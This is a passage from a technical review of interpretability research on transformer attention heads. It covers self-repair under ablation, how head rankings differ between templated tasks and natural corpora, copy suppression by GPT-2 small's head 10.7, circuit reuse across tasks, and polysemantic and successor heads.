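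*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the conclusion that self-repair is too noisy for a single explanation. It proposes that some later components always oppose an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. When ablation weakens the signal, the opposition also weakens, which looks like repair. To test this, the researchers varied the signal in graded steps while four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

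This account is more precise than "noise", but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested it only on prompts with a matched partner that has the opposite answer. The partner is needed to define the size of each step. Ordinary text has no such partner, so it is unclear whether the same rule would explain the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw on the Pile. The two studies also disagree about normalisation, which accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

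Rushing and Nanda observed that, on general text, the backup name mover heads from the indirect-object task sometimes copy names even without any ablation. They don't report how often this happens, but "backup" seems to describe what these heads do on the templates better than their role in the model. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it signals to the others that the job is done.

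They also mention an informal impression that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If that is right, self-repair adds noise to a ranking by total effect and also biases it, pushing late heads such as the name movers down relative to induction heads.

### Heads that matter only when others are missing

Ablating heads one at a time also misses heads that take over only when others fail, because removing such a head has no measurable effect while the others are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how badly this distorts a ranking, using the eight backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small as ground truth.

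Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup head comes above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave 0.603. They then ablated the three name movers, measured every other head again, and ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown, which gave 0.941.

The improvement depended on removing the right heads. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the task, the figure fell to about 0.40. Earlier researchers had identified the name movers for the indirect-object task, but on a corpus with no chosen task, nobody knows which heads to remove first. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible sets of three. The score would work on any text, because it compares the model's whole output and doesn't need a right answer.

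An approach that takes less compute is to remove all the seemingly useless heads together. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) proposes this as a test of whether such heads are truly inactive. If they are, the model should perform about as well without them, but if some of them can compensate for the loss of others, performance should drop when all of them are removed.

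### The choice of corpus

Even without self-repair, a head's corpus-wide score depends on the mix of texts in the corpus. For example, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that zeroing the output of head 16.25 in Llama 2-7B substantially raised the loss on GitHub code, but that the head was dormant on Wikipedia articles.

A study that used only Wikipedia would have classed the head as useless. In an average over a mixed corpus, the other text would dilute the head's effect on code. It therefore helps to report the score for each kind of text as well as the average.

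Many heads could be in this position. Xu classified heads by where they attend most and found that at least 70% attend mainly to the first token in Pythia-410M and in models with about a billion active parameters. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* cautions against judging a head by its attention weights alone, and also considers the size of what the head reads and writes.

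### Tracing contributions without ablation

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace a single prediction backwards from the final vector at the last token, without using ablation. At each step, they take the vectors that were added together to make the current one, keep those whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeat the process from the sources of those vectors. This produces a map of the heads and MLPs that contributed to the prediction.

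The share depends on how close each added vector *z* is to the total *y*:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each vector's importance is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total is (10, 0) and three components contributed to it:

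| Added vector | Distance from the total | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| (4, −1) | 7 | 3 | 33% |
| (−1, 0) | 11 | 0 | 0% |

Tracing needs only one run of the model and works on any text. On 50 indirect-object prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. Because tracing doesn't ablate anything, later components have nothing to compensate for.

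But the score measures how much a head's output resembles the total, not how much the head affects the prediction. A head that writes the same large vector on every text would score well, even if the vector carries no information about the text. A head that mostly writes against the total gets zero, like the last row of the table, although it may be correcting a mistake. A head also keeps its score if later layers cancel what it wrote. Finally, the method treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much one head changed where another attends.

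### Heads outside the indirect-object circuit

Ferrando and Voita tried the method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and counted how often each head appeared in the routes. Most of the heads they found belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published, but several heads outside it appeared on nearly every prompt.

Ferrando and Voita then traced the same model on contrastive prompts with three different names, and subtracted how often each head was important on these prompts from how often it was important on the original ones. The heads outside the published circuit disappeared from the result. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads perform generic functions used in processing any sentence of this kind. The previous token heads, which are part of the published circuit, were also important on both kinds of prompt.

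This fits the earlier point that mean ablation over three-name sentences can't detect a head whose output is the same on every sentence of a template. But the subtraction is a weaker test than patching, because it compares only how often a head is active, not what it writes. A head that copied "Mary" on one prompt and "Alice" on the other would be equally active on both. Subtracting the frequencies would remove it, while patching could show that its output matters.

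The result also depends on the contrastive prompt. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. When Ferrando and Voita changed the first year to end in "01", the heads for this task stayed as active as before, perhaps because the model still has to avoid "00". The same heads became less important when the first year ended in "00".

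### Tracing general text

Ferrando and Voita traced Llama 2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on 1,000 sentences of natural text from C4, a corpus of web pages. Heads that read mainly from the previous token were usually by far the most important in their layers. The researchers counted a head in this group if more than half of its influence came from the previous token at least 70% of the time. These heads are easy to overlook on templates because the model relies on them as much for the contrastive prompts as for the original ones.

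Some other heads in the lower layers join pieces of words. At the later pieces, they take information from the earlier ones, and at the first piece they contribute almost nothing. They are among the most important heads in their layers, but only at some tokens, so their average score understates their importance when a word is split.

An average over a corpus includes positions where the model hardly uses its heads. One distinctive cluster in the data contained 826 positions, 823 of which were the first full stop in a text. In most layers, all heads and MLPs contributed close to nothing at these positions.

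Ferrando and Voita then compared C4 with 1,000 sentences from each of several narrower sources. The heads that contributed most on addition problems were among the lowest-scoring on C4. The important heads for code, non-English text and addition differed from one another. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though several were active on only one of the two.

A head can rank near the bottom on web text and near the top on a narrow task. Tracing can't establish that the model needs the addition heads to add, because the researchers didn't remove them. But it does rule out the idea that the heads with the lowest C4 scores are useless everywhere.

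### Whether task rankings and corpus rankings agree

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on two synthetic tests, one of which was the usual test for induction heads on repeated random tokens.

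The other test identifies *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "tall, short", such a head would carry something like "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer.

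The top 2% of heads on the two tests hardly overlapped. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the other five had an overlap of 5–15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction test, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector test.

Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated heads from each group, sparing those in the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, and also a score on 10,000 passages from the Pile. The two measurements gave opposite results:

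| | Accuracy on tasks with examples | Token-loss difference on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | large effect, especially in larger models | smaller effect than induction heads |
| Induction heads | about the same as random heads above 1 billion parameters | larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters |

The gap on the Pile narrowed as the models grew, and in the smallest models neither group mattered clearly more than random heads.

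The score on the Pile is the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th, so it measures how much the model gains from a longer context, not its average loss. Suppose these losses are 3.0 and 2.6, a difference of 0.4. If ablating a head raises them to 3.3 and 2.7, the difference grows to 0.6. The score improves even though the model predicts worse at both positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports an effect of this kind, in which ablating most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase the model's use of context.

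Yin and Steinhardt's results show that the choice of test can reverse which group of heads looks more important, but not how well heads' ranking on a task predicts their ranking by average loss. Yin and Steinhardt ablated 1% to 20% of the model's heads at a time, so the results also don't rank single heads on the Pile.

Xu measured average loss in the planted-code experiment. The gap between retrieval heads and control heads was large on the task but almost disappeared on ordinary text. But the experiment used one small model and compared groups of heads.

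Xu also ranks heads without ablation, by how varied their outputs are over the course of training. In the models with about a billion active parameters, general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above the induction heads that the ablations had shown to be necessary. The ranking requires no task labels, but it doesn't measure how much a head affects the loss.

There is some evidence of agreement in a more recent model. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) scored 192 heads in the middle layers of Gemma 4 31B by how strongly they attend to matching words in 95 English sentences. It then trained small input and output layers around the frozen heads so that they could process strings of bits, and zeroed the heads one by one on four tasks, such as copying and binary addition. Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one task. On the English text, these heads ranked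 4th, 19th, 29th, 31st and 114th. If the two rankings were unrelated, the probability that at least four of the five would fall in the top 38 is 0.006.

This comparison relies on attention to English words, not corpus loss. The agreement also didn't extend to finer distinctions. When Bektursun ablated each head of one layer during a simulated robot task, the heads that scored higher on English tended to matter less.

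None of these studies ranks all 26 indirect-object heads by their effect on corpus loss, and there may be no published ranking, although researchers have measured the effect of single heads such as 10.7. Producing one would take little compute, since GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and the experiment needs one intact run and 144 ablated runs over the same text. The ranking would have to list each head's direct effect beside its total effect, because later heads compensate when the name movers are ablated, even on the templates. A ranking by loss alone could therefore put the name movers near the bottom on web text even if they copy names there all the time.

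## Task labels that turned out to describe part of a broader role

On the indirect-object task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of the right answer, so Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the same head on OpenWebText and found that it does this to most words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the text. The paper named this copy suppression and described it as the head's main role across all of GPT-2 small's training text. The workshop version (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) also covers Meta's Llama 2 models.

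### Copy suppression in three steps

Suppose the model is processing "All's fair in love and", which the proverb continues with "war". Copy suppression goes like this:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love".

The probability that "love" loses goes to all the other tokens, including "war". Without the head, GPT-2 small continues the phrase with "love".

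The same thing happens in ordinary web pages. In one passage about easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe" right after the first, and suppressing that prediction makes "passwords" more likely. In another, they predict "Beijing" right after "Beijing", but the next word is "Northeastern".

On the indirect-object task, the name mover heads produce most of the early prediction by copying "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and suppresses it, but not enough to change the model's answer. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with outputs from three-name sentences. Head 10.7 then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and the two attention weights differed by only 0.08. Whether head 10.7 attends more to "Mary" therefore depends on other heads having predicted "Mary".

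This also explains part of the self-repair on the task. If researchers ablate the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress. Together, these two heads account for 39% of the compensation.

### Why suppression hurts on the templates but helps on web text

Whether suppression helps depends on how often the copied word is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 60%, and the head lowers its logit by 1. The probability of "love" falls to about 36%, and the probability of every other word rises by a factor of about 1.6. The loss is then 0.52 nats higher than without the head if "love" comes next, and 0.48 nats lower if another word does. The head therefore reduces the average loss if "love" comes next less than about 48% of the time. If it comes next 40% of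 the time, the average loss falls by about 0.08 nats.

In the indirect-object templates, researchers always count "Mary" as the right answer, so suppressing "Mary" can only lower the score. In natural text, the name doesn't always come next, and a model that has copied it from earlier in the text may give it too high a probability.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 small needs this kind of correction. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head directly affects the model's overconfidence, which is how far its probabilities exceed the share of its predictions that are correct. Most heads increased overconfidence, while head 10.7 reduced it more noticeably than any other. They caution that the reduction may be a side effect of copy suppression rather than the reason the head formed.

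### The head's effect on loss

McDougall and colleagues also measured how ablating the head changes the model's loss on OpenWebText, which was about 3.03 nats for the intact model. Mean-ablating the head's direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102 nats, and ablating only the paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. They did not report the effect of ablating both at once, but if the two effects add up, the total is about 0.012 nats, or 0.4% of the loss. The head that lowers the score on the templates therefore improves the model's predictions on web text, mostly by acting directly on the output.

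The benefit is concentrated in a small share of the text. The 5% of tokens where the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its loss-reducing effect, which works out at about 0.1 nats or more per token there. McDougall and colleagues sampled from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before the head runs, one of the model's ten most likely next tokens already appears in the context.
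- That earlier token is one of the two that the head attends to most.
- That token is also among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. This is strong evidence about where the head helps most, but the sample excludes the other 95% of tokens, and there is no figure for how often randomly chosen tokens meet them all.

At individual tokens, the head hurts the prediction almost as often as it helps. Its average effect is positive (10.7), so its gains outweigh its losses overall. Most heads in the last three layers also directly hurt the prediction at more than a quarter of tokens.

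### Tests on the weights

Examples from a corpus can't cover every word, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's weights on GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary. They used the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes, to calculate how the logits would change if the head attended only to a single token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head suppressed most. For 98.86%, it was in the most suppressed 5% of the vocabulary.

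Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". This makes sense if the head corrects indiscriminate copying, because one "of" doesn't make another more likely, so the earlier layers would be unlikely to copy it.

The researchers then checked the result on OpenWebText. In 78.24% of the cases where the head gave an earlier token an attention weight above 10%, that token was among the ten most suppressed. The weights therefore give a fairly accurate picture of what the head writes on real text.

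To test the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, McDougall and colleagues built a query for each token in the vocabulary from the direction that represents predicting that token, then compared the query with the keys for all tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key.

The head responds mainly to what the model is predicting, and much less to the current input token. The researchers checked this because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to turn its final vector into predictions, so the head might have been matching any two copies of a token, as a duplicate token head does. When they built the query from the token's input vector instead, the match was much weaker.

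Both tests show what the head would do if a prediction were all it received. In a real text, the vector at "and" contains a prediction of "love" along with information about grammar, position and other possible continuations.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To find out how much of the head's behaviour on real text these properties explain, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else. At each position, it works as follows:

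1. Rank the tokens in the context by how strongly the model predicts each of them as the next token, just before the head runs.
2. Keep what the head reads from the top 5%, and replace what it reads from the rest with an average.
3. From what remains, keep only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

For the proverb, the head can still read "love" and suppress the prediction of "love". It can't pass on anything from "fair", and it can change the predictions of other words only as a side effect of that suppression.

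The score is

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

CSPA stands for "copy suppression-preserving ablation". $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on OpenWebText between the intact model's predictions and its predictions under CSPA. $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the same average when the researchers mean-ablate the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The score is 100% if CSPA leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it changes them as much as the mean ablation does.

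| Part of the ablation applied | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Keep only what the head reads from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Keep only the suppression of the token the head reads from | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from tokens that the model already predicts, so restricting the head to those tokens removes little of the effect. Restricting what the head writes removes more. One likely reason is that the head also suppresses related words. For example, after a mention of "private prisons", it attends to "prisons" but lowers the model's prediction of "prison" the most. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the token the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but was not first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as a plural, another verb form or a capitalized version. The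 researchers suggest that "semantic copy suppression" might be a better description.

The researchers also sorted the tokens into 100 equal groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed the model's predictions. Copy suppression explained the largest share of the effect, 88.1%, in the group where predictions changed most.

### What the 76.9% figure leaves out

The 76.9% figure is a share of the change in the model's predictions, not of the time the head spends on copy suppression, and it depends on how that change is measured. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average effect on loss, but only 45% of the total when the absolute change in loss is summed over every token, so that increases and decreases can't cancel out.

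McDougall and colleagues attribute part of this gap to improbable tokens. If the right token has a probability of 0.1% and the head halves it, the loss rises by 0.69 nats, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence hardly changes because so little probability moved. The special ablation also tends to discard such cases, because it keeps only tokens that the model strongly predicts. The 45% figure is a reason to be careful with the claim that copy suppression is nearly all the head does.

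The 76.9% score is also weaker evidence than it would be if ordinary heads scored close to zero. When the researchers applied the same ablation to all heads in the last three layers, 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. The head's weights set it apart more clearly, at least in where it attends, since most other heads don't match predicted tokens with earlier copies in this way.

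The account is least complete in explaining what makes the head attend to a token. The ablation uses the model's predictions to decide which tokens to keep, but leaves the attention weights as they are. In a stricter experiment, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the query that represents a prediction of that token. This explained just 25% of the effect. The share rose to 61% when they also included related tokens and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in total.

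Even then, the attention was badly wrong in some places. In 39 of the 57 worst cases, the real head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers think the head is still doing copy suppression there and that their method fails to detect it. This is plausible, but it means they can describe what the head does more accurately than when it does it. They acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be.

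### The same role under other names

McDougall and colleagues also connected two labels from different narrow tests. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had described heads that find a repeated pattern, as induction heads do, but lower the probability of the token that followed last time. In a text with "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", such a head makes "Obama" less likely. Copy suppression would have the same effect if an induction head had already predicted "Obama".

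McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on two tests, one using repeated random tokens and the other using indirect-object sentences. Among heads that suppressed the copied token on both tests, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score on each. Researchers who studied only the indirect-object sentences called 10.7 a negative name mover, and researchers who studied only the random tokens might have called it an anti-induction head, but neither label would suggest its effect on "Adobe".

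The connection is less clear in larger models. In Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the researchers found heads that suppress copying on web text, but the effects were weaker, and some of these heads did not suppress copying on repeated random tokens. On the indirect-object task, the heads didn't divide into positive and negative ones. A search for copy suppression using the indirect-object templates could therefore have missed it in these models.

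A suppressing head can also help on the indirect-object task if it suppresses the other name. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found this in the Pythia models. Early in training, Pythia-160M favored "John", the repeated name, and picked the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was falling. Several heads were already copying "John", and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. The head that lowers "John" in the fully trained model gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at this stage.

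Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the suppressing head's final weights into the early model. In three Pythia models, this produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement in logit difference from full training. The order of events fits McDougall and colleagues' theory, one of several they offered, that such heads form to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier heads. But the experiment used the indirect-object task, so it doesn't show whether the Pythia head suppresses copied words in general.

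*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) also finds suppression in questions with several right answers, where a model has to avoid repeating an answer it has already given. Attention in later layers lowers the logits of earlier answers, which resembles copy suppression. Most heads both promoted and suppressed tokens, so both functions were spread across many heads. However, the criterion was loose, because a head counted as suppressing if it lowered the logit of any one of four tracked tokens.

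*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the heads that affect learning from examples in the prompt are "writers", which support the answer, and others are "cancellers", which work against it. The cancellers attend 9 to 17 percentage points less than the writers to the example answers, and more to the opening part of the prompt's format. That doesn't look much like copy suppression, in which a head attends back to a predicted word, so a head that works against the right answer on a task isn't necessarily a copy suppression head. Testing the cancellers on a corpus, as McDougall and colleagues did with head 10.7, would help determine what they do.

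### Heads shared by two tasks

Another way to look for a broader role is to test whether the same heads matter on a second task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, using GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first repeated the indirect-object study and found the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 small.

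The second task was Colored Objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. It begins with one solved example to show that the answer should be a colour. The prompt contains no people and no act of giving, but the model again has to pick one of several words in the context and copy it.

Merullo and colleagues traced the circuits for the indirect-object task and Colored Objects with path patching and compared the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. On Colored Objects, induction and duplicate token heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads (the equivalent of name movers) copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the middle. On the indirect-object task, three inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name.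 On Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about which object the question concerns. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among the three colours.

GPT-2 medium is bad at Colored Objects even without any ablation. It always answers with one of the three listed colours, but only 49.6% of its answers are right. The inhibition heads are active, but they attend to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads, along with negative mover head 19.1, to attend only to the two wrong colours:

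| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, by 8.7 percentage points on average, and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. These changes are more informative than the higher accuracy, which is not very surprising because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. They show that the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads away from colours as well as names. This supports a broader description of the inhibition heads as helping the model choose among candidates in the context.

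Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also shows that a head label from one model may not apply in another. On the indirect-object task, the head attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit. This helps the model, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small hurts performance. Head 19.1 was the most important head for GPT-2 medium's logit difference. On Colored Objects, it mostly attends to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

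### Why two tasks are weaker evidence than a corpus

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects partly because it seemed to need the same strategy as the indirect-object task. A high overlap in the heads used by two such tasks shows that those heads aren't limited to names, but it is weak evidence of how they behave on tasks chosen for other reasons.

The researchers also traced two less similar tasks. The circuit GPT-2 medium uses to name a year later than the one in the prompt has 18 components, of which three also belong to the indirect-object circuit and four to the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit it uses to name a country's capital has 16 components, and four of them are shared with both the indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits.

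Those four shared components are all mover heads. To answer "The capital of France is", they attend to "France" and promote "Paris", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. This third task therefore shows that "choosing among candidates in the context", the description suggested by the first two, is too narrow. A fourth task might change the description again. A sample from a corpus doesn't remove this problem completely, but it includes many uses of a head that nobody thought to test.

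A corpus also lets researchers measure how much of a head's effect a description covers. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's direct effect by one measure and 45% by another. There is no such measurement for the mover heads of GPT-2 medium, so choosing among candidates might account for most of what they do on web text or only a small part of it.

The overlap also depends on the model and the cut-off. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% as the smallest cut-off that included all the heads they had assigned to either circuit. In a preliminary check on larger models, they compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task. Five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Of the ten heads in GPT-2 XL most important for the indirect-object task, four still acted as mover heads on both tasks and one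 as a negative mover head on both. Heads can therefore play the same role on both tasks even when different heads matter most on each.

### Starting from the weights

Researchers can also begin with a head's weights and look for a role without choosing a behaviour first. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turn the output side of each head into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

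$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

Here *E* contains the input vectors of all tokens, *W* is the head's OV matrix written in the opposite order, and *U* converts vectors into logits. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" estimates how much the head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France".

Elhelo and Geva then collected pairs of words for 20 relations, such as country and capital, or adjective and comparative. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the highest entries in the first word's row. To measure suppression, they looked for the second word among the lowest entries instead. They applied the method to six models, including Llama-3.1 70B.

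The scores were checked against what the heads wrote on short prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names. For producing a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could read only the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend normally. The weights alone can therefore be a poor guide to what a head does in context.

They also zeroed the heads with the highest scores for a relation. In one model, removing the capital-city heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 95%. Accuracy on control tasks hardly changed when the capital-city heads were removed. Removing the heads for comparatives was less selective. It lowered accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%.

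This approach can reveal operations that nobody would have written a template for. Elhelo and Geva had GPT-4o describe the strongest patterns in each head's table, and obtained descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One of the new operations was extending a period of time, such as "day" to "month" or "month" to "year". But the table covers only what a head writes, so it can't show how often the head attends to "day".

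An informal study posted on a forum examined the QK matrix of head 1.5 in GPT-2 small. This head attends from a word to other words of the same kind, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "green", but not to the word itself or earlier copies of it. If the context contains no other words of the same kind, the head attends to the first token.

The author first measured this behaviour on shuffled lists of animals, colours, numbers and similar words. Ablating earlier components showed that the head needs only the identity of each token, as processed by the first MLP, and makes almost no use of its position. The author could therefore compute the head's attention score for any pair of tokens in the vocabulary without using prompts. When the author grouped 3,000 common tokens by these scores, most of the groups had a recognisable theme.

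The scores also offer an explanation of why words avoid themselves. The author split the QK matrix into a symmetric part and a remainder that has no effect on a word's score with itself. For a token with vector *x*, the score with itself is then

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i^T x)^2$$

where each *p* is a direction (an eigenvector of the symmetric part) and each λ is its eigenvalue. The squares can't be negative, so only directions with negative eigenvalues can lower the score. Of the 64 eigenvalues in the author's analysis, 33 were negative. The count alone is weak evidence, because the symmetric part of a random matrix would also have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A better test was to change the negative eigenvalues directly. Shrinking them made words attend to themselves more, while words of the same kind continued to attend to one another.

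Unlike the label "negative name mover", this description of head 1.5 doesn't come from a single task, and it covers words that no template contains. But it describes only where the head attends. The study didn't examine what the head writes after "cat" attends to "dog", or measure how much removing the head would raise the model's loss on natural text.

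## Heads that do several unrelated jobs

Head 10.7 has one main role, copy suppression, which researchers first described too narrowly. Other heads seem to have no main role. A *polysemantic head* performs several unrelated jobs in different contexts, so even an accurate account of one job leaves out the others. A head with a single job is *monosemantic*.

### One broad job or several

A polysemantic head and a badly described monosemantic head can look the same at first, because in both cases researchers name the head after one task and then find it active on unrelated text. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, explained the difference in a forum discussion. In his example, someone finds a neuron that responds to golden retrievers and calls it a golden retriever detector, but later learns that it responds to floppy ears on several kinds of dog. The neuron had a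 single function all along, which the first description got wrong.

In a discussion of induction heads, another researcher cited Redwood's analysis as a sign that these heads do an unknown amount of work besides induction. Olah replied that the analysis mostly described induction more precisely, and the other researcher agreed that it didn't really bear on how much other work the heads do.

One way to tell whether a head does one job or several is to look for a single description that predicts what it does on new text. "Suppresses words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context" covers "Mary", "love" and "Adobe", and is specific enough that it could easily fail on the next passage. "Helps to predict the next token" fits nearly every head, so it tells us almost nothing about what a particular head will do. No exact boundary separates descriptions that are specific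 enough from those that are too general, so the same behaviours can count as one job or several.

Olah thinks induction is at least the main job of most induction heads, based on an informal look at many random examples. He also argues that a head with one dominant job and a few minor ones is nearly as useful for circuit research as a monosemantic head, because the minor jobs interfere only a little.

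The problem is worse when a component mostly does something unrelated to the task being studied. Olah ran into this when he studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions. He quickly found patterns, but on the full training data the components he had identified did other things, often as their main activity. He describes the investigation as very casual and gives no figures.

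### Head 1.4 in a four-layer model

An informal study posted on a forum in 2023 examined head 1.4 in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. Earlier work on how this model completes Python documentation had found that the head acts as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attends to the last few tokens in another.

The authors ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data, a mixture of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights. A row lists how strongly one position attends to itself and each earlier position. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row.

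The head most often attended to the last few tokens. The next most common rows were inactive ones, in which it attended to the markers at the start and end of a text, followed by rows that fitted no category. About 87% of rows fitted no category at two tokens, a new line with three spaces of indentation and a new line with seven. The authors believe that in most of these rows the head attended to an earlier line with a bigger indentation, a pattern their categories didn't include.

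Attention patterns alone don't show that the model uses what the head reads. The authors therefore chose three behaviours and wrote templates for each that resembled code in the training data. They then forced the head to attend only to the start marker, at one position at a time:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Top prediction correct: intact | Top prediction correct: ablated | Probability of correct token: intact | Probability of correct token: ablated |
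|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Ablating the head at other positions in the same prompts had little effect, so the damage came from losing the behaviour in question rather than from a general sensitivity to ablating this head.

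This study found the behaviours in natural text and then tested them with templates, which avoids naming a head after the only task anyone has tried. Because the ablation figures come from templates, they show that each behaviour can matter a great deal, but not how much each contributes on ordinary code. The authors also made little progress on how the head produces these patterns, so two of them could still come from the same rule.

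### Successor heads on the Pile

Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The researchers identified successor heads from the heads' weights. They took tokens from sequences such as numbers, days, months and letters, passed each token's vector through the first MLP and then through a head's OV matrix, and calculated the resulting logits. A head was correct on "Monday" if "Tuesday" got a higher logit than any other day. Heads that were correct on more than half of the tokens counted as successor heads.

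A test like this can find only succession. To see what else such a head does, Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the Pile, each 512 tokens long. They mean-ablated the direct effect of head 12.0, which had the model's highest succession score, and looked at the tokens where this raised the loss. Most of the benefit came from four behaviours:

- *Succession*: the next token is the successor of one of the five tokens that the head attends to most, as when "15" follows "14- and".
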